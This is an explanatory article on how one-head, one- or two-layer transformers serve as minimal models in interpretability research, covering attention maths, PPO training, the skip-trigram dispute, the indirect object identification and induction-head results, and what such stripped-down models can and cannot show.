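# Single-head shallow transformers as minimal models of what self-attention does in learned sequence behaviour

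## How a one-head transformer works and how it is trained

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the numbers in a list. Its distinguishing part is self-attention, in which units called attention heads let each position in the sequence take in information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with eight heads running in parallel in every attention layer. Later language models grew much larger, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. In a network of that size, many parts could be responsible for any one behaviour.

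Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a trained network's computation from its learned parameters. Some researchers in this field train transformers with a single attention head and one or two layers on small tasks, such as picking the largest of four numbers or sorting six. These models have only the parts needed for the behaviour under study, which leaves few places where that behaviour could come from.

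### From tokens to vectors

The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In language models, most tokens are fragments of words. In the small models, they are often integers, but the network starts with them as arbitrary labels. Any numerical order among them, such as 7 being greater than 3, has to be learned in training.

The model stores a learned vector, the token embedding, for each item in its vocabulary. The number of coordinates in that vector is the model's width. A separate table holds a vector for each position in the sequence, the position embedding, and the model adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. Without position embeddings, the network would treat its input as an unordered bag of words (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). A learned position table has a fixed number of rows, so a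 model that uses one cannot take a sequence with more tokens than the table has rows.

### Inside the attention head

The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query from $i$ with the key from every position $j$ that it may draw on. The comparison is a dot product, scaled down by the square root of the key dimension $d$:

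$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This number is the attention score. The scaling is meant to help training. If the coordinates of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so without it wide models would produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the gradients of the next step, the softmax, almost vanish, which stalls learning.

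The softmax turns a row of scores into shares that sum to one. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The result is the attention weight. Suppose a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the mix is

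$$0.67\,(1,0) + 0.24\,(0,1) + 0.09\,(1,1) = (0.76,\ 0.33).$$

A last learned matrix, the output matrix, maps this mixture back to the width of the model.

Scores and weights are easy to confuse, partly because authors do not agree on the names. *Machine Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the scores "logits", a word that most writers on transformers keep for the network's final outputs. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies one-head agents trained to sort short lists. Its formula for "attention weights" stops before the softmax, but it describes the values as lying between 0 and 1, which fits weights better than scores. The confusion is harmless when only the order within a row matters, because the softmax preserves that order and the position with the highest score also has the highest weight. The softmax does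 change the gaps between entries. In the example, the scores are evenly spaced, while the weights differ by 0.42 and then by 0.15. A claim about the largest difference between two entries can therefore depend on whether the researcher measured scores or weights.

Adding the same constant to every score in a row also leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The absolute size of a score therefore means little by itself, and comparing scores across rows is risky.

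Most of the small models use a causal mask, as the GPT family does, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. With the third position masked, the scores 2 and 1 from the example would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The first position can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1. Only the last position can attend to the entire sequence, so its row of weights is the natural one to examine when the model gives a single answer about the whole input.

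### Around the head

The model adds the head's output to the vector already at a position instead of replacing that vector. This is called a residual connection. It preserves the original embedding alongside whatever the head adds, so information can also bypass the head.

A standard transformer also has a feed-forward layer and layer normalisation. The feed-forward layer takes each position's vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. It can do a lot of computation at each position but cannot move information between positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that it holds two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and reported much less success in understanding it than in understanding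 attention. Minimal models often omit this layer. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. It makes training easier but complicates the algebra. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, arguing that everything in it except the division by the standard deviation can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices.

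A layer is a set of heads that work in parallel on the same input, plus a feed-forward network if there is one. Each head has its own matrices and its own table of attention weights, and the layer sums the heads' outputs. A layer with one head has only one such table, which weights all the information that moves between positions in that layer.

### The whole model on one line

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a model with one layer, one head and no feed-forward layer, which makes it attention-only, and they also did without layer normalisation. It receives four integers between 0 and 63 and has to name the largest. Its width is 32. With slightly changed letters, the computation is:

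$$
\begin{aligned}
h^{(0)} &= xE + P \\
A &= \text{softmax}^{*}\!\left(h^{(0)} W_Q W_K^{\top} h^{(0)\top} / \sqrt{d}\right) \\
h^{(1)} &= h^{(0)} + A\, h^{(0)} W_V W_O \\
\text{logits} &= h^{(1)}_{\text{last}}\, U
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ specifies the token at each position, $E$ and $P$ are the token and position embeddings, and the four $W$ matrices produce queries, keys, values and the head's output. The star on the softmax denotes the causal mask. The unembedding $U$ converts the vector at the last position into a number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The model's answer is the one with the largest logit. Together, the matrices contain 8,320 learned numbers.

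Substituting the first three lines into the fourth splits the output into two sums:

$$
\text{logits} = \underbrace{A_{\text{last}}\,(xE+P)\,W_V W_O U}_{\text{through the head}} \;+\; \underbrace{(x_{\text{last}}E + P_{\text{last}})\,U}_{\text{direct path}}
$$

The direct path runs from the last token's embedding straight to the output, so it carries no information about any other token. In a language model, it can represent only which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "Obama" after "Barack" (an example from Elhage and colleagues).

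The term that passes through the head contains two separate circuits. The query-key circuit, built from $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ with the embeddings on either side, determines where the head attends, and so fixes $A$. The output-value circuit, $W_V W_O$ between the embeddings and $U$, determines what an attended token adds to the output. If we ignore position, each circuit is a 64-by-64 table. Each entry in the first table is the score between a query token and a key token, before scaling. Each entry in the second is how much full attention to one token would raise or lower the logit of one answer.

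Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different seeds, the random starting points of training, and found the tables quite easy to interpret. The head attends to the largest number and copies it. In the query-key table, the score hardly depends on the query token and rises by about 1.24 each time the key token increases by one. Since $e^{1.24}$ is roughly 3.4, the number 41 receives about 3.4 times the weight of the number 40. In the output-value table, the largest entry in nearly every row lies on the diagonal, so a number that receives attention raises its own logit. The exceptions are the smallest numbers, up to about 6, which are seldom the maximum of four draws. The direct path contributes almost nothing.

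This split is exact as long as the model has no feed-forward layer and no layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues justify reading the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. If we run the model once, record its attention weights, and run it again on the same input with those weights held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinear step was the softmax that produced the weights. The resulting tables are legible but can still be large. With a language model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single output-value table has some 2.5 billion entries.

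### What counts as shallow

"Shallow" has no fixed definition for transformers, but in work of this kind it usually means one or two layers. Elhage and colleagues used two layers or fewer, though typically with twelve heads per layer. Bhalla and colleagues used one or two layers with a single head in each. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) treats models with more than two layers, or more than one head, as extensions of its main setting.

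In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the second head builds its queries, keys and values from vectors that the first head has already altered, so the score between two positions can depend on tokens at other positions. Besides the direct path and the first head alone, the expansion of the output now includes the second head alone and the path through the first head and then the second. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

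### Training on right answers

All the matrices start out as random numbers. In supervised training, each example comes with a correct answer. A softmax over the logits gives the model's probability for every possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct one received. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. Software computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which the loss would rise fastest if the parameters moved, and the training rule takes a small step the opposite way:

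$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. As Phuong and Hutter note, practitioners mostly use a refinement of this rule called Adam. Nobody tells the head where to attend. The gradient reaches the query and key matrices through the softmax, and they change in whatever direction makes the right answer more probable.

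### Training on rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards rather than correct answers. In each state, the model, now called an agent, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. For the sorting agents of Bhalla and colleagues, a state is the current order of the list, an action swaps two neighbours, and the reward is 1 when the list is sorted and −0.001 after any other swap. The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it gives each action in each state. In a transformer agent, the policy is again a softmax over output numbers.

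Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so training needs a rule for weighting delayed rewards. The discount $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.90 at ten steps away and 0.37 at a hundred, which favours finishing early. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than that expectation.

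Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction to move in:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

with $N$ as the number of steps in a batch of experience and $\hat A_t$ as the estimated advantage at step $t$. The formula is a close relative of supervised training, which also follows the gradient of a log-probability. There the probability belongs to the correct answer. Here it belongs to the action that the agent happened to take, and the advantage decides the sign and size of the push. The agent's own behaviour also determines which states it ever learns from.

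### PPO, actor and critic

Large changes to the policy are dangerous, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, because they can undo what the agent has already learned. Schulman and colleagues designed Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, to hold each change down. It compares the new policy with the one that collected the data through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises the batch average ($\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$) of a clipped product:

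$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\!\left[\min\!\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

Take $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an action that had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.33 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.27 and is flat below that. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it can still correct a move in the wrong direction. If the probability of a good action drops to 0.20, the unclipped term applies and its gradient pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range, but updates driven by other samples can still push it out. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping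 as an approximation to an explicit constraint on the size of the update that takes little compute.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and clipping at 0.1 averaged 0.76. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because performance collapsed on one task. The policies were small conventional networks, so the results support the method in general but don't show how well it works for transformers in particular.

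Estimating the advantage takes a second output. The part of the agent that chooses actions is the actor, and the part that predicts $V(s)$ is the critic. After each step one can compute how much better things went than the critic had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. If the critic valued the old state at 0.50 and the new one at 0.60, and the step cost 0.001, then with a discount of 0.99 the difference is about 0.09 and the action becomes more likely. PPO usually adds up these differences over the following steps and shrinks each later one by a further factor of $\gamma\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate difference counts, and the estimate leans heavily on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ it rests on the rewards that actually arrived, with the critic filling in only what lies beyond the end of the recorded stretch.

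Training then goes in rounds, which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out as a loop. The current policy acts for a while and records what happens, the critic's predictions turn the record into advantages, and an inner loop of gradient steps updates actor and critic before the next round starts with fresh data. When the two share parameters, a single objective has to cover both:

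$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}})^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$$

The middle term penalises the critic's errors. The last term is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over several actions. This discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weights of these two terms.

In a minimal model, the actor and critic normally share the transformer. Bhalla and colleagues feed one vector from the transformer into two linear layers, one for the actor and one for the critic. Unless the code blocks this, errors from both layers are backpropagated to the same query, key and value matrices, so predicting reward may shape the agent's attention pattern as much as choosing the next swap does.

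## What a stripped-down model can show, and what it cannot

### The case for removing parts

When a large network learns a task, the ability could lie in any of its heads or feed-forward layers, or in several of them together. Removing parts before training rules out some of these explanations. Bhalla and colleagues make this argument for their sorting agents. They removed as much of the model around the attention head as they could, so that they could attribute what the agents learned to self-attention and reinforcement learning. In a one-layer, attention-only model with one head, any effect an earlier token has on the final answer must come through that head.

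A small model also makes an explanation easier to write down and check. The one-layer model has only two paths from input to output. Each further one-head layer doubles the number of paths, so four layers have 16, and 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, would have about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The inputs are also few enough that a researcher can run the model on all of them instead of estimating its accuracy from a sample. Six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways, and the model that picks the largest of four numbers has 16.8 million possible inputs. Training also takes little compute. Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 agents, enough to tell a common solution from one that a particular random seed happened to produce.

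Elhage and colleagues applied this reasoning to a sequence of models, starting with one that has only the direct path and no attention. With one layer of attention, a model can learn what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A changes the probability that C follows the current token B. A second layer makes induction heads possible. Adding one layer at a time shows which abilities depend on the extra layer. They presented this as a first step towards understanding larger models and called the missing feed-forward layers a major weakness of the work.

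Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention*, went further and left out training as well. Their transformer is a physicist's model, a single head that acts on the same tokens over and over, as if every layer of a network were identical. The query and key matrices are the identity, so a token attends most to the tokens that resemble it. The value matrix is the identity with its sign reversed, so the token then moves away from whatever it attended to. Each token is a vector $x_i$ of fixed length, and one step is

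$$x_i \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Big((1-\gamma)\,x_i - \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push, and the normalisation restores the vector's length. A second setting, $\beta$, multiplies the scores before the softmax and so controls how sharply attention concentrates on the most similar tokens.

This creates a feedback loop in which the tokens' positions determine the attention weights and the weights move the tokens. In two dimensions the tokens lie on a circle. If they are evenly spaced and the push is moderate, they do not move, because for each token the weighted average of the others points along that token's own direction, and subtracting it changes only the token's length. A stronger push makes this arrangement unstable. Depending on the settings, the tokens then alternate between two arrangements, move chaotically, or gather in clusters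 that keep flipping. In an earlier study without the reversed sign, the tokens settled into static clusters. The model has no trained weights or feed-forward layer, so only the feedback loop can be driving the motion.

The model is also simple enough to allow a proof that, on the circle, no attention weight can exceed $e^{2\sqrt{2}\beta}/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. With $\beta = 1$ and 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.017, so attention stays spread out even when the motion is chaotic. But since nothing in this model is learned, it offers no evidence about what training would produce. The three physicists warn against equating its behaviour with the concentrated attention that others have observed in trained transformers.

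### Four meanings of "attention explains it"

Suppose a one-head model learns a task, and a researcher concludes that attention explains how. This could mean four different things.

The easiest claim to establish is that this architecture is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A single trained model that is right on every input proves it, no matter how many other runs failed. When the sorting agents had to order eight numbers, only 37.4% of those wider than 16 chose a correct swap every time, but that is enough to show sufficiency. Failed runs don't prove that the architecture is insufficient, because training can miss a solution the architecture can represent.

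To support a claim that learned attention is necessary for a behaviour, a researcher has to train comparable models with fixed attention, for instance with equal weights for all positions. These models must fail across many seeds despite receiving as much training and tuning as the originals. A single success refutes the claim. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Networks with constant attention, which still had a feed-forward layer to compute the answer, also reached 100% accuracy, so learned attention is not necessary for this task.

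A researcher who makes a mechanism claim is claiming that a specific computation inside the trained head causes the behaviour, for example that the head attends to the largest number and copies it. High accuracy is weak evidence for such a claim, because different computations can give the same answers. To test it, the researcher has to intervene in the trained network, for instance by overwriting attention weights, and check that the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

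A training claim is that the particular training method produced the behaviour or the mechanism. Supporting it requires a second group of models with the same architecture, trained on the same task by a different method.

In this field, "sufficient" and "necessary" are also applied to parts of a single trained network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls a circuit sufficient if it still performs the task when the rest of the model is removed, and necessary if the model fails without it. A head can be necessary in that sense simply because this particular network came to rely on it. The same architecture trained with fixed attention might have learned the task another way.

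### Factors that never vary

All 475 sorting agents had single-head attention and learned through PPO. They differed mainly in width, sequence length, amount of training and seed. Comparing them can show what width does, but even adding more agents of the same kind wouldn't show what attention or PPO does, because every agent would still have both.

Although every agent has an attention head, a researcher can test what the head contributes without training a second architecture. The attention weights change with each input, and the researcher can set them by hand while leaving the rest of the network alone. If the agent then picks the wrong swaps, in the pattern that the proposed mechanism predicts, the researcher can attribute the agent's normal choice of swaps to the head.

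PPO can't be switched off in the same way, because it shaped the parameters during training and is not a component of the finished network. Only further training runs can establish what it contributed. Bhalla and colleagues credit the "interaction" of self-attention and reinforcement learning, which would mean that the effect of learned attention depends on the training method. Testing this would take four groups of models: learned attention trained on rewards, learned attention trained on right answers, and fixed attention trained each way.

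### Does a smaller model learn the same solution?

The main objection to minimal models is that leaving out a part may change what the remaining parts learn. Without a feed-forward layer, a model may use its head for work that a full transformer does elsewhere. An accurate account of the small model's head would then be misleading about the heads in a full transformer.

The addition networks of Zhong and colleagues are a good test case. After training, their embeddings place the numbers around a circle. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The sum, 390°, is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles means multiplying coordinates of the two vectors, which attention can do.

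In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two vectors instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 falls on a line through the centre at 15°, and so does the midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, such as 6 and 7, so the line identifies the answer. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A Pizza network should therefore give the right answer a lower logit when the two inputs are far apart on the circle.

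Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with constant attention but not in one with standard attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also blended the two designs by replacing each matrix of attention weights $A$ with $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the networks shifted from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a higher $\alpha$, so width also affected which algorithm they learned.

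Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons just after attention, grouping neurons that share a frequency. In two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, these inputs formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variance. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The resulting distributions for learned and constant attention were about 0.02 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical. They were 0.10 and 0.12 from the distribution for a network without attention that simply adds the two embeddings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had already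 argued that all such networks use a single algorithm.

The disagreement is partly about how different two solutions must be to count as separate. Zhong and colleagues based their distinction on logits and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared an intermediate stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that concatenates the two embeddings, and it learned a torus instead of a disc. They count this as the same family because a disc is a flattened torus, but a stricter count would make it a second solution.

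Their reply also weakens the case for crediting attention, because if networks with constant attention learn almost the same representation, learned attention is not what produces it. Neither study removed the feed-forward layer, the part that minimal models most often lack, so the objection remains open for the models where it matters most. The objection mainly affects conclusions about larger models, though. Claims about what the small architecture is sufficient to do, or about the mechanism in one trained network, don't depend on what a larger model would have learned.

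### Two alternatives

A researcher can avoid the objection by analysing a complete pretrained language model. But it isn't practical to try every input or retrain a frontier model from a hundred seeds, as it is with a small model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reviews such work. Some methods are coarse and treat whole attention heads as single units. A finer method produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Many methods first translate the network's activity into a learned set of features, so the resulting circuit may partly reflect that translation.

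Their approach keeps the heads and layers but removes most of the connections. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 small tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss.

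One task was to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two feed-forward neurons detect a quotation mark and register its type, and a head in a later layer attends to the mark and copies the type forward. Studying an attention-only model could not have revealed how the two components share the task, because such a model has no feed-forward neurons. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake, which suggests that sparse training did not produce an unusual solution here.

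Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and their small circuits can still misrepresent how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then compared those circuits with the models they came from. In one model, a head attends strongly to a person's name to choose between "he" and "she". In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, but still gets the pronoun right because the remaining value vectors respond almost only to names. Drori removed units by setting them to zero, and concedes that freezing them at their averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

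Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write short rules for when a given weight matters, and tested the rules on new text. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the sampled nonzero weights had rules that passed the strictest test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. They sampled only feed-forward weights, so these figures don't cover the attention heads.

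## Choosing heads, layers and parts: what one head can and cannot compute

A small model can fail at a task because it lacks a part that the task requires, or because training did not find a solution that its parts allow. In the first case, changing the seed or learning rate will not help, and the researcher has to add a part. Neither failure shows that the task is too hard for transformers in general.

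A claim that an architecture cannot represent a behaviour needs a proof. A researcher can refute such a claim by hand-setting weights that produce the behaviour.

### Either-or rules and the skip-trigram dispute

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer, attention-only transformer as skip-trigrams plus a table for the direct path, and argued that a researcher can read both from the weights without running the model. In a skip-trigram table, each earlier token adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the logit of each answer, given the current token.

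Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, challenged this description with a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. Either of the first two letters alone leaves T and F equally likely, so a model that only adds up a fixed amount for each letter cannot solve the task.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve this task. The first head gives B a very high attention score, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q a very low score. If the string starts with B, then B takes nearly all the attention, and its value vector adds nothing to the output. If the string starts with A, the head attends to C or D, and raises the output for T if it finds C and for F if it finds D. The second head swaps the roles of A and B. A takes nearly all the attention and adds nothing, and in strings that start with B, the head raises the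 output for F if it finds C and for T if it finds D. The solution depends on the softmax, because a high score for B reduces the attention to C and D.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that this is competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to one protein binding strongly and blocking another. The co-author had not realised that competition could produce such behaviour, but said the paper's skip-trigrams were never meant to be independent. The two still disagreed about what counts as understanding. Shlegeris thought an attention score means little until one knows the other scores in the row and the inputs that actually occur, while the co-author worried more about explanations that fit a narrow set of inputs and fail elsewhere. These interactions arise in trained models as well as hand-built ones. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a one-layer,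 two-head model that learned a nonlinear function of several earlier tokens and solved its task perfectly.

With a single head, the four-string task is impossible at any width. The difference between the logits of T and F is a weighted average of what each token contributes, plus a constant from the direct path. Multiplying it by the softmax's denominator $Z$, which is always positive, leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a plain sum:

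$$Z\,(\text{logit}_T - \text{logit}_F) = f(x_1) + g(x_2) + h$$

$f$ depends only on the first letter, $g$ only on the second, and $h$ on neither. The sum has to be positive for AC and BD and negative for AD and BC. Adding the two sums in either pair gives $f(A)+f(B)+g(C)+g(D)+2h$, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no weights can meet all four conditions. The argument applies to a model with no feed-forward layer and no layer normalisation.

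The same rearrangement mostly settles the dispute for one-head models. For a given current token, a single head's top prediction always matches that of some skip-trigram table with separate entries for each position, though the probabilities can differ. The rearrangement no longer works with two heads because they have two denominators.

### A task that one head did not learn

In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and earlier work traced a circuit for it in GPT-2. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced it to bare names. The model reads a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and a second marker, then has to predict the name that occurred only once. With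 six names and two possible orders, there are $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The models had a width of 8, no feed-forward layer and no layer normalisation.

A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. It had learned that the answer is one of the names in the prompt, but not which one. The head attended about equally to the first two names and copied both. Adhikari concluded that a single head cannot both find the right name and copy it.

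A single head that only copies names and attends by position cannot predict the name that appears once in both of these sequences. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be its attention weights on the three names. After "John Mary Mary", John must have the higher logit, which requires $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$. After "John Mary John", Mary must have the higher logit, which requires $w_2 > w_1 + w_3$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2w_3$, which is impossible because a softmax weight is never negative. If the head instead lowers the logits of the names it attends to, the four absent names get the highest logits.

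But one head can solve the task by encoding the name in the attention weight instead of the value vector. If we number the names from 1 to 6 and set each score to the logarithm of the name's number, the weight is proportional to that number. The value depends only on position: +1 for the first two names, −1 for the third and 0 for the markers. The head then correctly computes $2 + 5 - 5 = 2$ after names 2, 5 and 5, and $2 + 5 - 2 = 5$ after names 2, 5 and 2.

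The softmax divides this sum by a denominator that varies with the names. Giving the start marker a very high score keeps the denominator almost constant. If the marker's exponential is 1,000 and the output matrix multiplies the result by 1,000, the output $y$ is within 0.1 of the correct number. The unembedding can then set the logit of name $n$ to $2ny - n^2$, which is largest when $n$ is closest to $y$. This construction fits easily into eight dimensions. So the one-head model failed because training did not find a solution, and Adhikari's result does not show that one head is too few.

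Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads reached 100%. Each head has dimension 4 instead of 8, so the model has the same number of attention weights as the one-head model, 256, but applies a second softmax.

Adhikari compared the heads' outputs with the sum and the difference of the two name embeddings. One head is additive: it attends about equally to the first two names and outputs roughly "correct + incorrect". The other is contrastive and outputs roughly "correct − incorrect". Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one. The heads' roles are not perfectly separate, since the contrastive head's output also has a component along the sum. When Adhikari retrained the model without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%.

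Adhikari describes the contrastive head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is the answer. That can only be true on average. In a one-layer model, the score between the final marker and an earlier name depends only on that name and its position. If the first two names are John and Mary, the ratio of their attention weights is the same whichever of them comes third. The same averages would arise if the head scored some names much higher than others and gave a bonus to the third position. The head would then attend to the third position when the repeated name scores higher, and to the answer when the answer scores higher. Over all pairs, each would receive about half the attention.

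Two layers with one head each also solve the task. In the first layer, the third name's attention pattern depends on which of the earlier names it repeats, and the final marker can use that information in the second layer. The two versions of the study differ on how the layers combine. In the preprint, Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the inputs to the second head's queries, values and keys in turn. Accuracy dropped by about 100%, 93% and 27%, and Adhikari concluded that the model relied on queries and values. Adhikari (2026), the workshop version under the same title, attributes the composition mainly to query-key interactions. The later account should take precedence, though the preprint's percentages do not support it well. This model also has twice as many attention weights as the one-head, one-layer model, so its success is not due to depth alone.

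### Why induction needs a second layer

Some tasks provably require a one-layer transformer to be very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this for the task that induction heads perform, which is to output whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a one-layer model with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits per stored number to solve the task on sequences of length $n$, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

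The proof treats the transformer's computation as a message between two people. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a position in that list. Alice sends Bob one message, and he has to use it to work out the bit at his position. Since she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

Alice and Bob combine their inputs into one sequence. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of Alice's other bits, and the sequence ends with a second question mark. If Alice has 0, 1, 0 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?. The first question mark is followed by 1, so a model that solves the induction task outputs 1, the bit Bob wants.

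In a one-layer model, the head's output at the last position splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$Y = \frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

$N_A$ is the sum of the value vectors of Alice's tokens, each multiplied by the exponential of its score, and $Z_A$ is the sum of those exponentials. $N_B$ and $Z_B$ are the same for Bob's tokens. The query comes from the final question mark, which both of them know, so Alice can compute her part alone. She sends Bob $N_A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$, suitably rounded, and he computes the answer. This takes about $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$. The message needs at least $k$ bits, and $n = 2k+1$, so

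$$hmp \geq \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The argument works because Alice's part does not depend on where Bob put his question mark. The score for a candidate answer cannot depend on the token just before it. A first layer removes this obstacle by letting each position take in its predecessor. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) builds the solution this way, with two layers, one head in each and no feed-forward layers. The first layer stores each token together with the one before it, and the second finds the stored pair whose first member matches the current token. The width can stay fixed as sequences get longer, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

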